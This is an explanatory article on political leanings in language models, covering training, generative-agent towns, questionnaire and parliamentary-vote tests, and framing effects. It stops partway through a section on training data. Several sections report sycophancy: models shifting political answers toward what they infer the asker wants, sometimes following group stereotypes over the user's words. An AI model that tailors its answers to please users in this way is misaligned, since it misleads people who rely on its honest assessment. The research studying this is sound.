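# Political preferences in language models and their influence in shared virtual environments

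## What does it mean for a language model to have political preferences?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers also use them to voice characters in video games and to operate accounts that post and reply in online communities. When researchers ask a model political questions, its answers tend to support some policies more readily than others. Journalists and researchers often call this pattern a "political preference" or a "political bias". Both terms need explaining, because it is odd to say that a text-producing program has preferences and because a political tilt can appear in several different parts of an answer.

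### How a developer makes and runs a model

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The developer gathers a huge collection of documents, removes duplicates and low-quality text, and has the model predict the next word or word fragment. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the correct continuation becomes slightly more probable. What the model produces about taxes or policing therefore depends on who wrote about those subjects in the documents, and how much. But a model fresh from pre-training has no consistent voice, and will continue either a socialist pamphlet or a free-market editorial if given the opening.

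Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer first trains the model further on example conversations. People or other models then compare answers and mark the better one. The developer uses these ratings to train a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then tunes the main model until its answers score well. A rater's idea of a good answer about abortion and a company's written policy on political topics can both influence the model's answers through this process.

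Developers who build a product on the finished model usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. They might use it to request short answers that take no sides, or to give the model a persona, such as a conservative voter or a shopkeeper in a game. Some products also include web search and add the results to the text the model works from.

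The model then writes its answer one fragment at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment, and the software picks one at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable fragment. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different wording, and sometimes a different conclusion, so a screenshot of one answer is poor evidence of a pattern.

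### Inferring a position from behaviour

Political scientists have long faced a similar problem with politicians. They can't observe a senator's preferences directly, and senators have reasons to be guarded in surveys, so researchers work from recorded votes. *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics* (Clinton, 2012) reviews the standard method, which assumes that each legislator has a most-preferred policy, called an "ideal point", and votes for whichever option is closer to it. If x is the ideal point, y the policy if the vote is yes and n the policy if the vote is no, the legislator votes yes when |x − y| < |x − n|. Suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 10 and a legislator's ideal point is 3. A bill would set policy at 4, and without it policy stays at 8. The distances are 1 and 5, so the legislator votes yes. With hundreds of votes, researchers can use a statistical model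 to estimate the positions that best explain them, allowing for some error.

We cannot tell from votes alone why a legislator cast them. Party leaders may have applied pressure, or the legislator may have voted strategically with a later goal in mind. Clinton writes the estimated position as x* = x + p, where x is the legislator's true ideal point and p is the effect of pressure, and notes that x and p cannot be separated using only the votes.

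Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They define a model's ideology as the fairly stable positions it expresses under repeated questioning, which researchers can place on the same scales as those of human politicians. They use the term as shorthand for regularities in behaviour and make no claim about internal mental states. This definition also avoids a difficulty with the word "bias", which in statistics means a distance from the truth. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that politics has no well-defined neutral point from which to measure such a distance.

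The comparison with legislators fails in one respect. We can reasonably suppose that a senator has a true ideal point underneath the pressure, but Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model has no such single point, only a set of possible responses that shift with the role, instructions and wording it receives. Researchers therefore need a reference condition. They usually use the default position, which is the stance a model takes when nobody has given it a persona or told it anything about the user.

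Political preferences still require some consistency. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) take their standard from political science, which treats an ideology as a coherent and stable set of ideas. They gave models political statements, along with reworded versions and versions rewritten to express the opposite view. One statement praised a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections, and its opposite praised a leader accountable to both. A model that agrees with both statements shows a tendency to agree, and Faulborn and colleagues would not count it as leaning either way.

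Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which are models that have a memory and can act, would have beliefs and desires on many philosophical accounts. The sentences stored in such an agent's memory have meaning and help cause its behaviour, and some accounts require little more than that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an opposing proposal, by Shanahan and colleagues, to treat a model's dialogue as role-play with no inner self behind it.

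In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings. In one setting the cases concerned whether a patient had kidney disease, and in another whether a player in a party game was secretly the werewolf. Smolin and Wilder tried to summarise a model's answers on each case as one number, a degree of belief. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. The concept of belief is therefore useful for predicting what such models do, but Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief consists in this predictive success. Their questions also concerned facts, which differ from views on what a government ought to do.

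The dispute matters less for political influence than one might expect. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) describes a model's output as "assertion without asserter": there is nobody behind the statement to answer for it, but it can still affect the person who reads it.

### Four answers about rent control

Imagine that a user asks four chatbots whether their city should cap rents, and gets these invented replies:

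- "Yes. The city should cap rents, because tenants need protection now."
- "A cap lets families stay in the homes where their children grew up, and it spares older tenants the fear of eviction. Some landlords object."
- "I can't discuss political topics."
- A balanced-sounding summary of the debate, accurate in every sentence, whose links lead to a tenants' union and two housing charities.

A model that answers "yes" when asked whether rents should be capped takes a stance, meaning it supports or opposes a particular policy. A reply that vividly describes how a cap would benefit families but omits landlords' reasons for opposing it takes no stance, but it has a slant, meaning its framing, selection or wording of material favors one side. A chatbot that declines to answer has refused. A summary can also be slanted through its choice of sources, which a reader may notice only by following the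 links. A questionnaire that asks models to agree or disagree with a cap would detect the "yes" but miss the slanted reply.

Developers make similar distinctions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores ChatGPT's answers separately for personal political opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals, and language that dismisses or amplifies the user's view. The company accepts that an answer can be biased even when every fact in it is correct. It excluded web search from the evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources.

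Those systems can have their own political leaning. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) rated the political leaning of the news outlets that AI search products cited. Left-leaning outlets received 26.3 percent of the news citations from Google's models, 23.6 percent from Perplexity's and 14.5 percent from OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets received 1.2 percent or less from each. The shares depend on where the raters drew the line between left and centre, and a list of sources does not show how an answer used them.

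A model can also refuse political questions more often in one language than in another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a test by Urman and Makhortykh in which Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. The refusals expressed no political position, but they left Russian speakers with much less information than English speakers.

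### Left, right and a second axis

Political scientists often describe ordinary voters' positions on two dimensions, rather than the single line from left to right that most people use. *How different are cultural and economic ideology?* (Johnston and Ollerenshaw, 2020) separates an economic dimension, which covers redistribution, regulation and social insurance, from a cultural or social one, which covers national boundaries and traditional morality. Rent control belongs mainly to the economic dimension, and abortion and immigration mainly to the cultural one.

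Americans with traditional views on culture typically favour free markets as well. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) tested whether this pattern holds elsewhere, using surveys of more than 325,000 people in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. The study paired each of three cultural attitudes (on sexual morality, immigration and women's work) with each of two economic ones (on social welfare and private ownership of business). Depending on the pair, right-wing cultural and economic views went together in only 7 to 21 percent of nations. In 34 to 58 percent, people with right-wing cultural views were more likely to hold left-wing economic ones. The average correlations were tiny, between −0.01 and −0.06, so in much of the world a person's cultural views are a poor guide to their economic views.

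Malka and colleagues call the rival pattern "protection versus freedom". Some people want both traditional norms and a state that shields them from economic risk, while others want less of both. The pattern was more common in formerly communist countries, poorer and more traditional countries, and among people who paid little attention to politics.

A single left-right score hides the difference between economic and cultural views. Someone who wants strict limits on immigration and state ownership of industry gets the same centrist score as someone with mild views on everything. A model whose answers favour both redistribution and liberal abortion laws looks left-wing to an American. But in countries where supporters of redistribution tend to oppose liberal abortion laws, the same answers match one group of voters on welfare and their opponents on abortion. Faulborn and colleagues therefore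 report separate economic and cultural scores for each model.

### Characters that remember and plan

Besides answering one person at a time, a language model can control a character that continues from day to day among other characters. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) made this idea widely known with Smallville, a small simulated town of 25 characters. Each character began as a paragraph describing its job, a few traits and some relationships. The same ChatGPT model produced the behaviour of all 25.

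A generative agent is a language model combined with memory, planning and the ability to act, so that it behaves as a single character over time. Verbs such as "remember" are shorthand here, and Park and colleagues say the same of their own wording. They compare their agents to animated Disney characters, which are believable without having real agency.

The memory stream is a running log, in plain English, of what the character has done and observed. It soon grows too long to give to the model in full, so the software scores each entry for recency, importance and relevance, and selects the entries with the highest totals. The recency score falls with each game hour since the software last retrieved the entry. The model rates importance from 1 to 10, with tidying a room at 2 and asking someone on a date at 8. Relevance measures how close an entry is in meaning to the current situation.

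Reflection condensed the log into general conclusions, such as that a student was devoted to his research. Two or three times a day, once enough important entries had accumulated, the software had the model write questions about recent events and draw these conclusions. The software then added them to the log, where the model could use them to draw later ones.

Without planning, one character would have eaten lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock. To keep the day coherent, the model drafted it in five to eight broad blocks, split these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and revised the plan when something unexpected happened.

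Park and colleagues introduced two pieces of news, each known at first to only one character: a Valentine's Day party and Sam Moore's campaign for mayor. After two game days without further intervention, 13 characters knew about the party and eight knew about the campaign. Some had discussed Sam's merits, and one complained that he was out of touch. In a separate test, 100 people judged the characters' interview answers more believable than both answers from versions with parts of the design removed and answers that crowdworkers wrote in character. The test did not measure whether real townspeople would have talked or voted the same way.

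The town also had features that matter for politics. A user could walk in as a visitor, and the characters treated the newcomer like any other resident. A user could also address a character as its "inner voice". When a user did this to tell the pharmacist John Lin to run against Sam, Lin entered the race and told his family. The characters were also too agreeable. Isabella, the party's host, rarely turned down a suggestion, and over time her stated interests became more like those of her neighbours. Park and colleagues suspect that post-training caused this, and they warn that generative agents will inherit any flaw in the underlying model. All twenty-five characters also ran on the same model, so they were less independent than they looked.

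A shared virtual environment is an online space where many participants, human or artificial, are present and affect what the others see. Smallville with a visitor is a simple example. Multiplayer games, social virtual-reality worlds and social networks for agents also qualify, but a private chat with an assistant does not. Games have long had non-player characters (NPCs), which software controls. Most follow a script written line by line, but an NPC built as a generative agent can say things that aren't in any script.

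### From training to a shared space

The worry that a model's leaning could shift political opinion in shared virtual environments depends on a series of causal steps, and the evidence for each step is separate.

1. Training gives the model a default position. If the model's answers flip whenever someone rewords the question, there is no stable position to pass on.
2. The default position reaches the text that people see. It may not, because most requests have nothing to do with politics, because a system prompt can override the default, or because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what it takes the user to think or want.
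3. The text changes what readers think or do. Readers may skim it, distrust it or agree with it already.
4. Agents carry the leaning into a shared space and affect the people and other agents there. A strongly written persona may mask the leaning, or the agents may mostly talk among themselves where few people see them.

The concern is weaker if any link fails, and researchers have not always distinguished between the links. Aldahoul and colleagues object that earlier studies justify measuring what models express by citing the danger to voters, but never measure the effect on voters, which is not necessarily correlated with what models express.

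The chain describes influence that nobody instructed the agents to exert. An operator who wants agents to campaign for a candidate can instruct them to, much as a user instructed John Lin, and the model's own leaning then matters only if it interferes with following the instruction.

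## How are political leanings measured, and how far can the results be trusted?

To find out whether a model has a stable default political position, researchers mostly use tests that pollsters and election websites wrote for people. They show the model a political statement or proposal, record whether it agrees, and then place its answers on a scale or compare them with those of a group of voters or a party. Chatbots score left of centre on most of these tests, but researchers disagree about how much of that result comes from the model and how much from the test.

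### Quizzes, surveys and voting advice

The Political Compass Test is a public online quiz that has hardly changed since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. In *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023), Hartmann and colleagues gave the quiz to ChatGPT and placed it in the left-libertarian quadrant. Other researchers have since found a similar lean in dozens of models.

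Researchers can use polling data to compare a model's answers with those of real voters. The American Trends Panel, a regular survey run by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, shows how Democrats and Republicans answered each question. A researcher can put the same questions to a model and see whose answers it resembles, without first deciding which answer counts as left-wing. *Whose opinions do language models reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) used this method and found that leading models resembled educated, liberal Americans more closely than they resembled the public as a whole. Pew also offers a shorter quiz, the Political Typology, which sorts Americans into nine groups, from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives".

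Voting-advice websites compare a voter's positions with those of political parties. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, describes how Germany's Wahl-O-Mat works. The parties state whether they agree with each proposition on a list, the voter responds to the same list, and the site calculates a match percentage for each party. To test a model, researchers have it answer in the voter's place.

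Switzerland's Smartvote does the same with individual politicians, and nearly every member of the lower house has filled in its questionnaire. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* reports how 66 models answered it. All of them fell in a narrow region to the left of the parliament's average. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Leading models from 19 families also agreed with one another more than politicians within a single party do.

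### Measuring distance from a group of voters

To compare a model's answers with a group's, researchers need a measure that accounts for the order of the options, since "oppose" is closer to "favour" than "strongly oppose" is. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale for the model's distribution to match the group's.

Suppose a survey question has four ordered answers. The invented shares below show how often the model and the two parties' supporters choose each answer.

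| | Strongly favour | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Democrats | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Republicans | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Adding up each row from left to right gives running totals of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 for the model, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for Democrats, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 for Republicans. The gaps between the model's totals and the Democrats' totals are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, which sum to 0.2. The gaps between the model's totals and the Republicans' totals are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which sum to 1.2. The largest possible sum is 3, which occurs when everyone in one group picks the first answer and everyone in the other picks the last, so dividing by 3 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's distance is 0.07 from Democrats and 0.40 from Republicans.

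A model that gives the same answer every time can't match a divided public exactly. If this model always answered "strongly favour", its distance from Democrats would rise to 0.33, even though that is their most common answer, and its distance from Republicans would be 0.67. Many results therefore give the share of questions on which a model is closer to one party than to the other, which leaves out how much closer it is.

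### Votes on real proposals

The result of a questionnaire might depend on which few dozen statements were selected for it. Parliaments vote on thousands of proposals and record how each party voted. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often argues for that action, and told the model to vote for or against. In the Spanish test, it could also abstain.

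The study tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, plus a Norwegian model and a Spanish one. All of these are old or small by current standards. In each country, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. Rewording the instruction changed some individual votes, mainly for the smaller models, but did not change this order.

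Chen and colleagues also compared the models with each country's parties on an economic scale and a cultural one, using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on both. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the language models' votes. The same models were close to different parties in different countries. In the Netherlands, they came out near the centre-left on economics, but their cultural scores were about 5 to 6, close to the Christian Democrats. The Dutch progressive parties score 1 to 2 on the cultural scale, where lower scores are more liberal. In Norway, the models were much closer to the progressive parties, and in Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre.

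Chen and colleagues also used the motions to test whether a party's name alone changes a model's vote. They repeated the votes with a party named as the source of the motion, and compared the share of "for" votes with the share when no party was named. In a hypothetical example, if a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions without a name but 540 when they are attributed to Spain's far-right Vox, the index for Vox is −6 percentage points. The clearest negative values were for conservative and far-right parties, and GPT-4o mini showed the pattern strongly in all three countries. The text of each motion stayed the same, so its content can't explain the difference.

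*Progressive in Principle* found a different political leaning when models voted on Swiss referendums instead of answering a questionnaire. Eight leading models from different companies read official summaries of 48 national proposals and answered yes or no, and the study compared their answers with the recommendations Swiss parties publish before each vote. These models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the Smartvote questionnaire, but they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

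The paper's explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but give more cautious answers on concrete policies. However, Smartvote also includes concrete policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, so the contrast between principles and policies is weaker than this explanation implies. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, which the referendum summaries in the main comparison left out.

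A tendency to vote no would explain part of the result. Grok 4.20 rejected 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large rejected 40, and both turned down progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties do, so a model that rejects most changes will disagree with them whatever its politics. The opposite tendency could distort the parliamentary tests, because a model that votes for nearly everything will match whichever parties support the most motions. To interpret either test fairly, readers therefore need the model's overall rate of yes votes as well as its agreement with each party.

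Researchers have also begun to test models on politicians' own posts. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts from X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, half from ruling groups and half from the opposition. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions, then wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to accompany the post. The researchers dropped cases in which these answers contradicted each other. Most of the nine models tended to support posts by Ukrainian politicians and oppose those from Russia's ruling party, a pattern that a left-right score would miss.

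### How the format affects the answer

Most of these tests require a model to choose from a list of answers. Chatbots often decline to choose, or describe both sides, so researchers add instructions that force a choice. In *Political compass or spinning arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues found that models answered the Political Compass Test differently when nobody forced them to choose. The answers also depended on how the instruction forced the choice, and changed again when the models could write freely. A score from one forced-choice prompt may therefore differ from the views the same model would express in conversation.

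Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues measured the size of such effects in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026). They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model took the compass test in 300 configurations, which varied the language (14 in all), the instructions, the order of the answers and the letters or numbers that labelled them.

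The website does not publish its scoring formula, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers and worked it out from the resulting coordinates. Eighteen statements affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one affects neither. Each economic answer counts more than twice as much as a social answer. A program that always picked the first option, regardless of the statement, would score more than four points from the centre on the social axis. To remove this effect, they reversed the order of the answers and their labels in some runs and averaged the results. With this correction, a program that chooses answers only by position scores exactly at the centre.

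A score near the centre can mean that a model is ignoring the questions. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre. When Debevc and colleagues examined its answers one statement at a time, half pointed in the libertarian-left direction and half in the opposite one, as random answers would, so the model had no detectable position. About 70 percent of the largest Gemma model's answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, which is a consistent lean on this quiz.

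A model can also score near the center by giving mild answers, even if most of them lean the same way. When told to respond as a centrist, the largest Gemma model chose a "strongly" option on 21 percent of economic statements, down from 61 percent without the instruction. The share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71 to 64 percent.

Changing the language often moved a model's coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A shift of this size would leave Gemma 3 12B, which had an average economic coordinate of −2.7, on the left, but it could reverse the order of two models with similar scores. The Qwen models scored 0.33 points further left on economics when they reasoned before answering, although the two modes also used different temperature and answer-length settings.

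The language of a prompt can matter more when the question concerns a dispute between countries. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, including Kashmir, Crimea and the islands that Greece and Turkey dispute. They reversed the questions, added arguments and translated the prompts into the languages of the countries involved. The model's stance stayed the same through all of these changes in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. Translation had the largest effect, and models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used.

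Models differ widely in how consistently they answer across languages. On the Swiss referendums, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 percent of proposals, while Mistral Large did so on only 50 percent. A finding that language models are stable or unstable across languages may therefore depend on which models the researchers tested.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

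People answer survey questions differently depending on who interviews them, and sycophancy could produce a similar effect in models. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether it affects political scores. In April 2026 they gave six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's typology quiz and 1,540 Pew survey questions. They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, changing only what the prompt revealed about the asker. They collected 30,990 responses in total.

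With no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 divisive questions. Törnberg and Schimmel then placed one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models became closer to Republicans on most questions. On the compass test, five of the six moved from left to right. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect.

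In a follow-up test on the 30 most divisive questions, the models first had to name the answer the asker wanted to hear. The last column of the table gives the average share of replies that named the answer Democrats favour.

| Asker | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% | 75% |
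| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shifts were about eight times as large as the leftward ones, based on average changes in Wasserstein distance. Answers moved 0.081 closer to Republicans when a conservative asked, and 0.010 closer to Democrats when a progressive asked. The ratio is unreliable because the leftward shift is so small, and it came out at about zero when they averaged four runs of the experiment. The difference is less extreme when measured in questions, with rightward shifts of 28 to 62 points and leftward shifts of 10 to 17. The rightward shift was larger in every model.

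Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already adjust their answers to a left-leaning asker when the prompt doesn't say who is asking. When they asked the models to describe the asker, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. If a model already tailors its answers to what such a person would want, telling it that the asker is a progressive Democrat would change little.

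Some of their other results fit this explanation poorly. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models rated the unknown asker 3.9 on average, almost in the middle. Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student with civics homework or a retiree filling in a survey. On the 30 most divisive questions, these introductions changed the average distance from Democrats by 0.035 or less, while introducing the asker as a conservative Republican changed it by 0.47. If the default lean were mainly an adjustment to an imagined academic, introducing the asker as a retiree should have made more difference. The models may also have named the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted simply because it was the answer they were about to give.

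A ceiling effect could explain the asymmetry more simply. A model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has much less room to move left than right. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They accept that a ceiling effect predicts this pattern, but they also treat the pattern as a sign that the models are accommodating the asker and have no fixed ideology.

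Part of that correlation is built into the calculation. Suppose one model starts 10 points left of centre and another starts 20 points left, and both respond to the asker by ending 5 points right of centre. The first has moved 15 points and the second 25, only because the second started further left.

A model's starting position can correlate with its shift because the shift is calculated from the starting position. If B is how far left a model starts and A is how far left it ends, the rightward shift is B − A. The covariance between B and the shift is the variance of B minus the covariance of B and A. If B and A are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the starting position and the shift is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A correlation of 0.80 among six models is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation.

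Some models may also treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to play that role. Törnberg and Schimmel tried introductions that are harder to misread this way, presenting the asker as a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. The same asymmetry appeared, but the shifts were smaller. Role-play may therefore explain some of the original effect, but probably not all of it.

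### Identity, opinions and loaded words

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested separately how a user's political identity and policy arguments affect models' responses. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news event that contained evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of Pew's nine political groups, some included a first-person argument with no clues about who wrote it, and some included both. Three language models, two of which were also among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

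All 13 models shifted towards the politics they associated with the user's group, but the models that responded most to the user's identity often responded least to the user's opinions. Kimi-K2.5's responses to right-wing and left-wing identities differed by 15.8 points, but it moved slightly away from positions that users argued for. Llama 3.3 70B's responses differed by only 4.6 points for identity but 10.3 for opinions. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two kinds of susceptibility was −0.76.

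A sycophancy test that uses only stated opinions would therefore miss Kimi-K2.5's response to identity. In one case, a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" argued for a left-wing position, and Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right, following the group's stereotype rather than what the user had written.

Fu and colleagues' exact figures should be treated with some caution. The judging models' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on a sample of 100 comments). The identity prompts also contained more than labels. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives, for example, described the group as Republican-aligned. Törnberg and Schimmel's sentence about a conservative Republican likewise states an identity but makes no argument, so their results do not show how the same models would respond to a user who argues for conservative policies.

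Even a user who reveals nothing directly may use politically loaded words. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, wrote pairs of questions that differed only in such terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Changing the terms switched the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed ones.

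Models varied widely around these averages. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 percent. Loaded terms are also not perfect synonyms. "Illegal immigrants" emphasises a breach of the law, so a model that responds to that emphasis may be answering a slightly different question.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested questions with a built-in political assumption, such as a question about immigration that mentions either pressure on public services or economic growth. Opposing assumptions moved answers 1.14 points apart on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. In a third test, the researchers added short biographies of the user to neutral survey questions. Answers to users described as liberal and those described as conservative differed by 0.61 points for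 Claude Haiku 5.5 and by as much as 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. The researchers excluded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from this comparison because it gave usable answers to only 59 percent of the prompts and failed more often when the user was conservative.

Their results also conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models move right more easily than left. Compared with neutral survey questions, wording and assumptions that favoured the more liberal side moved answers by an average of 0.74 points, while those that favoured the other side moved them by 0.23. The two experiments used different questions and different kinds of cue, and the framed questions differed from the neutral ones in more than wording. Still, the conflict makes it hard to treat either asymmetry as a general property of language models.

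### How to read a political score

A score from one of these tests describes how one version of a model answers a particular set of questions, usually when it knows nothing about the asker. On questionnaires, the left-leaning result is well supported. All six of Törnberg and Schimmel's models leaned left on three different tests, and Debevc and colleagues still found the lean in their larger models after averaging over hundreds of test formats. A tendency to agree with statements doesn't explain the result. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements on the compass test for which agreement is the right-wing answer and only 20 for which it is the left-wing one, so a model that agreed with everything would score on the right.

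Scores are more useful for comparing models than for placing one model at an exact point on a political map. *Progressive in Principle* cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026), who found that the choice of model explained more than 90 percent of the variation in scores and the phrasing of the prompt less than 2 percent. But comparisons are fair only if every model takes the same test in the same language. Small gaps between scores mean little, because translation alone can shift a score by half a point or more.

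A questionnaire score doesn't reliably predict how a model will vote on a bill. It also can't replace tests of essays and everyday requests, or paired-prompt tests of whether a model treats both sides alike. Nor does it show how a model's answers change once it learns something about the user, so Törnberg and Schimmel recommend reporting how far the score moves when the asker changes. In their version of the compass test, which runs from −2 on the left to +2 on the right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had similar default scores of −1.1 and −1.3. When the asker identified as a conservative Republican, GPT-4o stayed on the left at −0.5, while DeepSeek-R1 moved to the right, at +0.7.

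## How does training data give a model a political leaning?

During pre-training, the software penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next. The penalty is −log p, where p is that probability. Suppose that in documents about housing, 70 percent of the sentences that begin "The city should" go on to support a cap on rents, and 30 percent go on to oppose one. A model that gives the supportive continuation a probability of p has an average penalty of

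−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The average penalty is lowest when p = 0.7, where it is 0.61 using natural logarithms. It rises to 0.69 if the model treats both continuations as equally likely, and to 1.39 if it gives the supportive one a probability of 99 percent. The model therefore does best by reproducing the split in its documents, regardless of which side has the better arguments.

A model predicts each word from everything before it, so whether it supports or opposes a rent cap depends on the setting. Nearly every continuation of a tenants' newsletter may support a cap, while nearly every continuation of a landlords' newsletter may oppose one. A user's bare question gives few clues about the writer, so the answer depends on who has written about rents in similar settings. Developers remove exact copies of an article from the training data, but if fifty websites have reworded it, it can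 still count fifty times. The answer to a question in Hungarian will also draw heavily on what people have published in Hungarian.

This reasoning predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. Most documents have nothing to do with politics, and post-training can change which of the many voices in the data a model uses.

### Training on partisan news and forums

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early test of whether training data causes a political leaning. They took two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and continued pre-training separate copies of each on six collections of text. The collections were left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and came from either news outlets or the forum site Reddit. All copies of a model started with the same parameters and received a similar amount of text, so the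 differences between them come from the choice of text, apart from chance.

Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction on the Political Compass Test. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 to 10. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text changed it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

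RoBERTa cannot hold a conversation, so Feng and colleagues had it fill in the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and "disagree". Its scores are therefore a rough guide to what a chatbot would say.

They then trained the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. On hate speech against Black people, the two copies trained on left-leaning text scored 89.9 and 89.8 out of 100, and the two trained on right-leaning text scored 88.8 and 88.0. The right-leaning copies were slightly better on hate speech against white people. The gaps are small, and there are exceptions to the pattern, such as the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts doing worst on hate speech against men. On misinformation, the left-leaning copies flagged more false claims from right-leaning outlets and missed more from left-leaning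 ones, while the right-leaning copies did the reverse. A political leaning in the training data can thus affect a moderation tool even if the tool doesn't generate political opinions.

### How much of the training data leans left or right?

Feng and colleagues deliberately chose partisan text, so their experiment cannot show whether ordinary training data has a leaning. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, analysis revised September 2026). They chose three models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose developers had released the data and whose pre-training collections do not overlap.

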